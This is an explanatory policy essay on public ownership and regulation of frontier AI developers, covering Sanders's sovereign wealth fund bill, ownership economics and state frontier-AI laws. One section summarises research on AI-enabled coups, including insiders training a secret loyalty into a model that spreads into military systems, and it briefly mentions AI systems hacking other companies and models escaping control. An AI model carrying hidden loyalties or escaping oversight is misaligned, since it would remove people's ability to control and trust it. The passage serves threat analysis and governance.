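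### Could the fund pay everyone $1,000 a year?

Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June's valuations. It suggests that an annual dividend of 5% could provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. The multiplication is correct:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,030 each

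The difficulty is finding $350 billion in cash. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, though he acknowledged that many of the companies make no profit. A company pays the same dividend on every share of a class, so for the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, together paid roughly $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

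The fund's half of Anthropic would be worth $650 billion at November's closing price, and 5% of that is $32.5 billion. Because the fund would receive only half of the dividends, Anthropic would have to pay out $65 billion a year. That is nearly all of its revenue at the latest pace and would leave almost nothing for computing.

Roll Call reports that the bill wouldn't allow the fund to sell shares instead, though the text says only that no payment shall require a sale. Either way, Congress would have to approve the spending every year and decide how to divide it between direct payments and health care, education or housing, so the bill doesn't guarantee anyone $1,000.

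Sanders's office adds that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. This is misleading because the fund would bear half of any fall in value, which would affect people who had come to rely on its payments. The government wouldn't lose money it had invested, though, because it would have paid nothing for the shares.

Even if the fund worked perfectly, it would pay each person $1,000 a year, or about $4,000 for a family of four. That is far less than a full-time American wage, which is typically around $60,000. For the fund to replace wages, the companies would have to become many times more valuable than they already are.

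### Smaller stakes from OpenAI, Trump and Anthropic

The companies have suggested giving up much less. OpenAI reportedly held talks in July about giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies put a similar stake into a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

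Trump likes the general idea. In June he told reporters that pieces of the companies "could be given to the American public". *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October he told TIME magazine "I might. Maybe I could do that" when asked about OpenAI and Anthropic. By late November he was talking about Nvidia. None of these remarks settled how large a stake would be or whether it would carry voting rights.

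The Trump administration has already made deals for stakes in companies besides Intel. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its figure from the Cato Institute, but Cato's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* reports that officials had completed 15 of the 41 deals and part of another four, and had only announced the rest. Officials chose these companies one at a time, mostly for their chips or critical minerals, which is quite different from arguing that every citizen should share in AI's wealth.

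On 18 October, Anthropic announced a fund of its own in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), committing 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value grows by another 50% from a set baseline. If it did so every time, the fund's stake would reach 15% once the company was worth about 7.6 times the baseline. The money could go to nonprofits or directly to particular groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI.

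The fund would benefit the public without giving it ownership. It would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so Anthropic would decide who benefits. Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares, even through a subsidiary, so the fund would probably have no votes.

The table assumes that each fund pays out 5% of its value a year. For OpenAI's idea, it counts every company in Sanders's estimate, which is a generous assumption.

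| Plan | Stake | Yearly income per American | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each company | About $1,000 | Half, cast by the commission |
| OpenAI's reported idea | 5% of each leading developer | At most about $100 | A small minority at most |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of Anthropic, perhaps more later | About $10 | Probably none |

Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. He then promised one SpaceX share to every child in America, a gift that Mother Jones' *One SpaceX share per child* (2026) values at about $10.8 billion. The magazine calls such gifts a misdirect because they do nothing about the pace of AI development or the lack of regulation. That criticism is fair if the concern is power. As a way to distribute money, ten dollars a year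 for everyone would make little difference, but Anthropic's $65 billion could do a lot for workers in a few badly affected trades.

### What Alaska and Norway did

Alaska set up its Permanent Fund in 1976 and puts part of the state's oil revenue into it. Residents have received a dividend every year since 1982. The amount varies (it was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025), partly because politicians argue each year over how much to keep for public services. Congress would have the same argument over how to divide the money from an American AI fund.

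Norway's fund is worth more than $2 trillion, or over $350,000 for each Norwegian. Sanders's fund would start at about $20,000 for each American. Norway pays no dividend to individuals. Its government may use the ordinary budget to spend the fund's expected return after inflation, roughly 3% of the fund's value each year.

Alaska's and Norway's funds both spread their money across thousands of investments. Norway's invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any company. Norway wanted its oil money to last after the oil ran out, so it avoided depending on one industry. Sanders's fund would hold half of every large company in a single industry and would not have to spread the risk. Alaska and Norway are good precedents for sharing income from capital, but not for using a fund to control companies.

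### What can shares do that a tax can't?

Public ownership has less advantage over taxation as a source of income than one might think. Suppose a company makes a profit of $100 and pays out whatever is left after tax. The federal government takes 21% in corporate tax, leaving $79, and a public fund with half the shares gets $39.50, so the public receives $60.50 altogether. A corporate tax of 60.5% would raise the same amount without the state owning anything. It would also cost shareholders about as much as giving up half their shares, because investors would pay half the price for a company that kept half as much profit.

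Shares give the public a claim on a company that may not make a taxable profit for years. The claim covers the company's worldwide business, even if it moves profits to low-tax countries. But the shares provide no cash until the company pays dividends or the fund sells some of them.

Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders prefer taxes to government shareholding. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they object that a government with shares would want the companies' value to rise and so would favour the companies' interests. They would tax data centres' energy use, as Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed, or tax AI output by the token. To influence how companies behave, they propose a public AI model that would compete with private ones.

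Their evidence is that the Norwegian fund's stakes in oil companies haven't made those companies greener. The fund usually owns only a few per cent of each company, so this is weak evidence about a fund that owns half. Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, is a better test because the state directly owns 67% of it, and the company still produces mostly oil and gas. But Norway also taxes oil profits at 78%, so the government would have a large financial interest in oil production even if it sold every share. A heavy tax on AI profits would give a government a similar interest in the AI industry.

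A tax on energy gives the government less reason to care about profits, and even a company that loses money has to pay it. But the tax couldn't easily pay for Sanders's dividend. If American data centres used 300 billion kilowatt-hours a year, raising $350 billion would take a tax of about $1.17 per kilowatt-hour, more than ten times what industrial customers usually pay for electricity. Developers would have to raise their prices steeply or move their data centres abroad. A modest energy tax might pay for retraining, but not for a basic income.

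### Votes on every board

Unlike a tax, shares can give the public votes. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, thinks this is the worst part of Sanders's plan. It warns that companies could use their government directors to win contracts or lobby for rules that keep out newcomers. Suppliers might then compete for the White House's favour instead of offering a better product.

The think tank's more distinctive objection is that the bill could weaken competition. American antitrust law stops one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, because the companies might then compete less hard. Under the bill, representatives of one commission, all with the same goals, would sit on the boards of Anthropic, OpenAI and every other large American developer. Large investment funds already own shares in competing companies, and economists disagree about whether this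 raises prices. But those funds hold a few per cent of each company, while the public stake under the bill would be half.

The bill forbids the commission from using its votes in any way that coordinates competitors' conduct. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when all the representatives are pursuing the same goals. The ban could also rule out one of the most useful things the fund might do. If every developer would test its models for another six months as long as its rivals did too, a shareholder with half the votes in each could arrange it. The commission couldn't, because that would be coordination. Congress could require the same delay by law without owning any shares.

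## What does public ownership add to regulation, and what does it risk?

A law can require a developer to test every model for six months, but it can't easily require the developer to test it well, because nobody can list in advance everything a good tester should look for. An owner doesn't need a complete list, because an owner can give new instructions whenever something unexpected comes up. This is the main economic reason to think public ownership might achieve something regulation can't. Ownership helps only if the state is a careful owner, and other industries provide some evidence about whether it would be.

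### When a contract can't specify quality

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) use Hart's theory of ownership to ask when a government should run a service itself or pay a private company to do it. If a contract could specify every part of the job, the choice wouldn't matter, because officials could demand the same work from public employees as from the company.

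In one model of government contracting, a manager can work on two things that the contract doesn't mention, which are improving quality and cutting costs in ways that lower it. If he owns the business, he can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the whole saving, while the government suffers the drop in quality. But he gets paid for an improvement only by negotiating with the government, and they split its value equally.

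A public manager needs the government's permission for either kind of change, so she has to consider any harm to quality. But she gains little from her ideas, because the government can replace her and still use many of them.

Here e is the effort to cut costs and i is the effort to improve quality. The saving is c(e), the damage to quality is b(e), and the value of the improvements is β(i). A prime mark (′) means the gain or loss from one more dollar of effort. Each person stops adding effort when their share of the gain from one more dollar falls to a dollar.

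| Who decides | Cost-cutting stops when | Improvement stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acting for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public manager | ½λ[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | ½λβ′(i) = 1 |

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of an idea's value that the government would lose if the manager left. The private owner ignores the damage b(e), so he cuts costs too far. The public manager does too little of both kinds of work. Private provision is therefore always cheaper in this model, but its quality can be better or worse.

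Hart and colleagues mainly had prisons in mind. American private prisons cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner, largely because they paid their guards less. The 463 professional standards for prisons mostly required a prison to have written rules and seldom specified what the rules should be. A law that requires AI developers to publish a safety policy can have the same weakness.

The company running a private detention centre in New Jersey hired guards who had previously guarded warehouse goods, which its contract allowed. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

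### Would a state-owned developer test its models better?

Suppose the head of testing at an AI developer has two ideas, each requiring $10 million of effort. The first would replace outside experts with automated tests, saving $30 million but missing some dangers. The second is a new test worth $30 million to the public.

A private owner adopts the cheaper tests because he gains $20 million no matter how much danger they miss. He also develops the new test because he gets $15 million, half of its value. A public manager whom the government could partly replace (λ = ½) would get only a quarter of the value of either idea, so she pursues neither. A manager whom the government couldn't replace (λ = 1) would get half, so she develops the new test, but she keeps the old tests if the cheaper ones would cause more than $10 million in damage.

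| Damage from the cheaper tests | Net benefit, private owner | Net benefit, replaceable public manager | Net benefit, irreplaceable public manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $25 million | $0 | $20 million |
| $30 million | $10 million | $0 | $20 million |
| $1 billion | −$960 million | $0 | $20 million |

Hart and colleagues assume that cutting costs never does more damage than it saves, which rules out the last row. That row matters most for frontier AI, because the damage from a missed danger could far exceed any testing budget. Good AI researchers are also hard to replace, which puts a public manager in a better position than a prison warden.

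The private figures are probably too high as well. A government pays for prison places and can offer more for better ones, but nobody pays an AI developer to protect strangers. Without that payment, the developer has no reason to create the new test, and every figure in the private column falls by $20 million.

The theory favours private owners for making models more capable. Hart and colleagues think private companies should design weapons, because the military can specify what a weapon must do and new designs are very valuable. AI customers can likewise judge whether a model writes good code and switch to another if it doesn't, but they have less reason to check whether the model would help someone else make a virus.

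The theory therefore suggests letting private companies build the models while a public body tests them and decides whether they are safe to release. Hart and colleagues note that regulation is a kind of incomplete contract, so this body would need the right to invent new tests and refuse a release for reasons nobody had listed. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests private developers' models, but it can't stop a release. Even with the power to do so, an outside tester would probably miss some of what goes wrong during training, which is the best remaining argument for public ownership of the developer.

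This assumes that the government cares about the damage. A president who wanted to beat China to superintelligence might tell the public manager to adopt the cheaper tests, and a manager who refused would have less protection than a private owner.

### What happened when governments sold companies

*From State to Market*, a survey of the research by Megginson and Netter (2001), reports that governments in more than 100 countries have adopted privatisation. It concludes that privatisation "works" in most settings, because the companies become more efficient and more profitable. One of the best-known studies, by Megginson and two colleagues (1994), compared 61 companies in 18 countries before and after their sale. Average profits rose from about 5.5% of sales to 8%, and the companies employed more people.

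This kind of comparison can't separate the new owner's effect from everything else that changed. Governments often introduced competition or better regulation around the same time, and these may have mattered more than the sale. Governments may also have chosen to sell the companies with the best prospects.

The survey is still a reason to expect a nationalised Anthropic to become less efficient. That would be a serious problem if the state wanted Claude to keep up with competitors, but less of one if the state had bought the company to slow it down. Profits are also a poor guide to how a public owner would handle safety, because they reflect very little of the harm to outsiders.

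### Reactors under competitive owners

American nuclear power is a more direct test of whether the profit motive makes a dangerous industry less safe. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition. Price-regulated utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared the new owners would neglect safety.

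Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at nuclear reactors after they were sold. She compared them with reactors that weren't sold, to remove any trend that affected both groups. An earlier version of the study, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), covers 103 reactors and estimates that unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%. These estimates are imprecise, but the new owners also ran the reactors more of the time, which created more opportunity for accidents. Per unit of electricity, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 28%, which is unlikely to be chance.

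The likely explanation is that a reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. A regulated utility could often charge its customers for replacement power, but a competitive company couldn't, so the company had a stronger reason to prevent faults that would stop the reactor.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in this kind of research and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply in the same volume. The sales probably made reactors neither more dangerous nor much safer.

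The study doesn't compare state ownership with private ownership, because investors had owned the utilities too. In a summary of her findings, Hausman (2014) warned that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants. An owner who expected to close a plant soon might skip repairs, just as an AI developer close to bankruptcy might skip tests.

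A regulator with the power to take models offline could give AI developers a similar reason to be careful. If it switched off all of Anthropic's models, the company would lose about $185 million in revenue a day at its latest pace. But the regulator would have to find the problem first, because a customer can misuse a model for months without interrupting the service, whereas a reactor fault often stops the reactor by itself.

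### Do public bodies obey regulators?

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares how often public and private facilities in the United States broke the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, and how regulators responded. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that the study covered over 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and over 4,200 water utilities from 2010 to 2013.

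| Facilities | Outcome | Public compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals | Breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals | High-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals | A fine after a violation | 20% less likely |
| Water utilities | Health violations | 14% more |
| Water utilities | Monitoring violations | 29% more likely |
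| Water utilities | Formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely |

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by arguing that public bodies face more political difficulty in paying for compliance. A private company can often raise its prices to pay for a new filter, but a public manager has to persuade politicians or voters to approve the money. The regulator's threats are also weaker against a public body. A fine takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and the Environmental Protection Agency can't put the US Navy out of business.

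Public bodies can also appeal to politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a court case over its plan to finish a dam that threatened an endangered fish. Congress then exempted the dam from the law protecting the fish.

Public ownership may not have caused all of the pattern the study found, because some public facilities serve places that no private company wants to serve, which may make the rules harder to meet. Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation, and suggested giving public bodies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

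A federal AI project would have far more money than a town's waterworks, so cost would be less of an excuse for breaking regulations. But lenient regulators could be a bigger problem. Suspending a single state project would leave its users with no replacement, unlike suspending one of several private developers, and the project's managers could tell the president that any delay would help China.

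### When the owner is also the regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission had this conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. The division that developed reactors also controlled much of the money for safety research, and it favoured work on a new type of reactor over testing the emergency cooling of existing ones. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the Commission's own scientists questioned whether that cooling would work.

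In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving its development work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy and its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as Rothwell explains in *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (1992). Regulation was already becoming stricter before the split. Benson's *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that new requirements multiplied and licences began to take longer around 1970. New environmental law and a 1971 court ruling had also put pressure on the old commission, and probably contributed to the change. The new regulator inherited much of its regulatory apparatus from the old one, according to *Nuclear Power Regulation*, in the AEI Journal on Government and Society.

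The split also left part of the conflict in place. The new regulator supervised private power companies, while the Department of Energy went on regulating safety at the government's nuclear weapons plants. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. A nationalised AI developer would need a regulator outside its department, preferably one the president couldn't easily dismiss.

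Even a minority shareholding gives the government some conflict of interest. OpenAI's proposed 5% stake for the government would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026). If a safety rule then cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on that stake, or $42.6 billion if it owned half the company. These losses are small compared with the federal budget, but politicians who had promised voters a dividend might still hesitate to impose the rule.

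*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) doubts that a government can credibly be a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority without firm barriers between these roles. Kalash proposes that a separate fund hold the shares, with few or no votes and no power over the models' outputs. The companies would get no exemption from competition, liability or safety law, and no automatic rescue. These rules would prevent the most obvious favours, but a finance minister would still see how a new law affected the fund.

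### How a few people could use AI to seize a state

A conflict of interest can make a government too lenient. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe another risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. They argue that the people who control advanced AI might be able to take over the government. Anyone seizing a country has always needed help from many people, who could refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

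AI could remove that protection if it became good enough to replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose help a usurper needs. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him, such as military drones that obey his orders even when they are illegal.
- A developer's chief executive, or a few employees, could train a secret loyalty into a model. If the armed forces used that model to write their software, the loyalty could spread to systems that nobody suspected.
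- A small group could keep the most capable model to itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone trying to stop them.

This requires AI systems well beyond those that broke into other companies' computers in the summer of 2026, though they need not have ambitions of their own. It also requires that armed forces trust AI with real authority, which they may be slow to do, and that nobody else has AI good enough to resist with. But a leader might not need drones. He could replace the civil servants who run elections and tax investigations with AI that never leaks or resigns, and do it gradually enough that no single step looked like a coup.

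Public ownership can both reduce and increase this danger. Hart and colleagues use nuclear weapons to explain why governments don't privatise their armed forces. If ministers suspect a general of treason, they can dismiss him immediately, but they might have to wait for a private company to break its contract before they could remove it. The same reasoning suggests that no private company should have sole control of an AI that could overpower the state.

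A private developer can refuse the government, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are among the uses that would most help a would-be dictator. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have replaced the people who refused. A private developer's ability to refuse is a protection, but it depends on unelected executives who could change their minds.

### One project or several?

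In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson consider merging American and allied developers into one project, like the national project Aschenbrenner predicted. They think this would end the race between Western companies and let the government help guard the project. They are less sure that it would calm the race with China or reduce theft, since a single project would also be a more attractive target for thieves. They tentatively conclude that merging would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power.

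Having several projects isn't automatically safer, because each has leaders who might try to seize power. If the chances are small, a rough estimate of the risk is:

risk of a seizure ≈ n × a × s

Here n is the number of projects, a is the chance that the leaders of any one project try, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a is 2%. With one project and a 50% chance of success, the risk is 1%. With five projects, the risk is below 1% only if each attempt has less than a 10% chance of success.

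There are good reasons to expect a large fall. Rival developers would have models nearly as good, which the government could use to find hidden loyalties or defend its networks. The armed forces could also avoid relying on one supplier. But these protections disappear if one developer gets far ahead, perhaps by using its own AI to speed up its research, even if all five companies still exist.

Merging five independent developers into one project would reduce the number of places where an accident could start, but it would also remove the rivals best able to resist an attempt to seize power. Whether someone prefers one project or several may reasonably depend on whether they fear an accident or a dictator more.

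### Thierer's and Sacks's objections

Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, objects to government equity stakes as well as full nationalisation. He thinks both rest on the idea that AI is too important to leave to markets and decentralised experiments. If governments co-owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical methods to develop. He fears for free speech as well as innovation, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

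His argument is strong against a single state project, which would have to bet on fewer methods, but weaker against a fund that owns 5% of every developer and never votes, because the fund doesn't have to choose between methods. His worry about speech applies whenever officials can influence a model's answers. Millions of people ask chatbots about politics, and they might not notice if a state-owned one began to describe the government's record slightly more favorably.

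In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship and control, and that having several strong companies made this harder. That November he ruled out a federal bailout of AI developers, saying that others would replace any that failed.

Hadshar and Davidson would probably agree with Sacks about the value of having several companies. But a government can form an alliance with an AI company without owning any of it. In June 2026, officials in the administration that Sacks had advised approved GPT-5.6's first customers one by one, which gave them far more influence over OpenAI than a passive shareholding would have. Techdirt's Mike Masnick makes a similar complaint about the government's stakes, which he sees as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the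 companies.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, another critic of central control, proposes that the government instead authorise several private bodies to inspect and certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

Competing inspectors would make it harder for one political party to capture the whole system. But they might also compete to be lenient, as critics accused credit-rating agencies of doing before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the government would still need some expertise of its own to notice when an inspector had become too lenient.

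### Comparing the risks to democracy

The proposed safeguards depend on who could abuse the AI and who could stop them. Most of the safeguards in the table come from Davidson and his co-authors, and those for passive shares come from Kalash.

| Arrangement | Who could abuse the AI | Who could stop them | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One private firm | Its leaders or a few staff | The government, if its own AI is good enough | Outside checks for secret loyalties; access to the best models for several independent bodies |
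| Several private firms | The leaders of a firm that gets far ahead | Rival firms and the government | The same checks at every firm; governments that buy from more than one |
| One state project | The head of government or the project's managers | The legislature, the courts and the project's staff | Models that refuse to help with a coup; oversight by more than one branch of government |
| Passive public shares | The same people as without the shares | The same people as without the shares | A separate fund; few or no votes; no exemptions from the law |

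Passive shares hardly change who controls the AI, so they neither cause this problem nor solve it. But Sanders's commission would hold active shares, with half the votes in every large American developer, so a party that captured it would gain influence over all of them at once. The bill lets one party hold four of the commission's seven seats, which is a majority.

Having several private firms seems the least dangerous arrangement, as long as none gets far ahead and the law applies to all of them. If technical progress leaves only one leader, a state project is probably better than a private monopoly, at least in a country where courts and voters can still remove the people in charge. The United States would have to set up safeguards before a single leader emerged, because once a project had AI that could overpower the state, its leaders could refuse inspections.

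## Which duties should bind every developer, and which should depend on the firm?

A law that applies to every developer still has to define "developer", and legislators can base the definition on either the AI model or the company. A model-based rule might cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, while a firm-based rule might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. For now, these rules would cover much the same companies because training the most capable models is so expensive. The choice will matter more as powerful models become cheaper to build.

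### The case for regulating companies

Model-based rules go out of date quickly, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models partly by using more computing power for each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but was almost certainly trained with too little computing power for the bill to have covered it.

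Officials also have to decide what counts as training. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 calculations for its final training run, 2 × 10^25 for a run that failed and 3 × 10^25 to generate practice problems. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but the final run alone is under it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out abandoned work would let developers avoid oversight of much of what they do.

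A legislature could base the rule on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a virus, instead of counting calculations. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about how to measure these abilities. A developer could also escape such a rule by not testing for them.

Some dangers come from how a company behaves, whatever its models can do. A developer might let spies steal a research method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews risky decisions. It might also combine two models that are each fairly safe on their own, such as a skilled software agent that knows no dangerous biology and a weak model trained on secret data about viruses.

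Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise a whole bank because its mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas they approve drugs individually because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The comparison works well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, where staff can watch for misuse and repair faults, but less well for an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall.

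One proposal would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This threshold would spare small companies the paperwork and let officials concentrate on perhaps five to ten American firms. A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one.

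A firm-based rule can still cover models. It might require a covered developer to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in any of its models. Officials would then not need to decide whether an updated version of Claude is a new model or an old one.

### Small companies with dangerous models

A rule triggered by spending could miss a company that builds something very dangerous with little money. If training costs keep halving every eight months, a company could match today's $1 billion model for about $60 million in 32 months, far below the rule's threshold. A small company might not even have to train a model from scratch, since it could download a good open-weight model and train it further on data about viruses.

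Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. They think firm-based rules would still be necessary, because the largest developers would encounter new dangers first. They also recommend spending heavily to protect hospitals, power grids and other essential services. That would be worthwhile under any system of regulation, but protecting people from a new virus is harder than repairing software.

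Company size helps predict which developers will reach a dangerous ability first, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous that ability will be once others have it. It therefore makes sense to require anyone who has a dangerous model to test and guard it, and to apply duties about staff, committees and secret research mainly to large developers.

### The thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act bases duties mostly on the model rather than the firm. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. Whatever their revenue, developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models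 from theft.

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and give extra duties to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies. The state figures in the table come mainly from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

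| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; some in 2028 |
| Training threshold | 10^25, or designation | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold for extra duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
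| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In California, every covered developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Developers must also not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping control.

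A developer above the revenue threshold must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. This matters because a company could use its best model for research long before selling access to it.

The EU's lower threshold covers more models and will stay useful for longer. If the calculations needed fall at the same rate as costs, a model equal to one at the American threshold will fall below the European threshold after:

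8 × log2(10) ≈ 27 months

The EU can also change its threshold more easily than California. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, while California requires only a yearly review. California's legislators wrote into their law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation might then be needed.

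The fines differ even more than the thresholds. A $1 million fine under the American laws equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its latest pace, while a European fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. But the American laws can also embarrass a developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California's reports are public, whereas the comparable European disclosures go to regulators.

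The laws in these three states may work almost like a national law because developers sell the same models everywhere, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress could still replace them, but its members haven't agreed on whether to, the Associated Press reports.

### What an audit can check

Illinois will require what Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification. Under the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and show it the unredacted documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

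The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own plan. Suppose the plan promises to test models' hacking abilities once a year. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the tests, but once a year may be far too seldom for a company that releases a model every two months. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no American law requires developers' safety practices to be adequate. It also says that the three leading developers have each retreated from or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. A public body should therefore set at least some of the standards.

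Good auditors may be hard to find. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of California's law would have required audits from 2030, to give the new profession time to grow. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors often know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers often have no formal audit experience. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which creates the same risk of leniency as private certification.

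The state laws would be a poor fit for a nationalised developer. Illinois's definition of a "person" covers companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so a federal agency that trained models would probably fall outside it. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. A government that took over a developer would need to place equivalent duties on itself, preferably before the takeover.

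### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for outside audits, but it is voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers:

- controls on models' abilities and behaviour, including unintended hacking
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
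- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

The accord has no threshold because it applies only to companies that chose to sign. Microsoft trains its own models, and its chief executive came to the White House meeting but didn't sign. A small developer with a dangerous model would have no obligations under the accord either.

On 3 December the companies agreed to have an external auditor and an internal team in place by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They aim for each board committee to meet by 31 January 2027. If they keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors about a year before Illinois requires them. This speed is the best argument for a voluntary agreement, since a legislature would probably have taken much longer.

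But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Companies could hire different auditors to run different tests, so the results would not show which company was safer. A company could also drop the audit without breaking any law.

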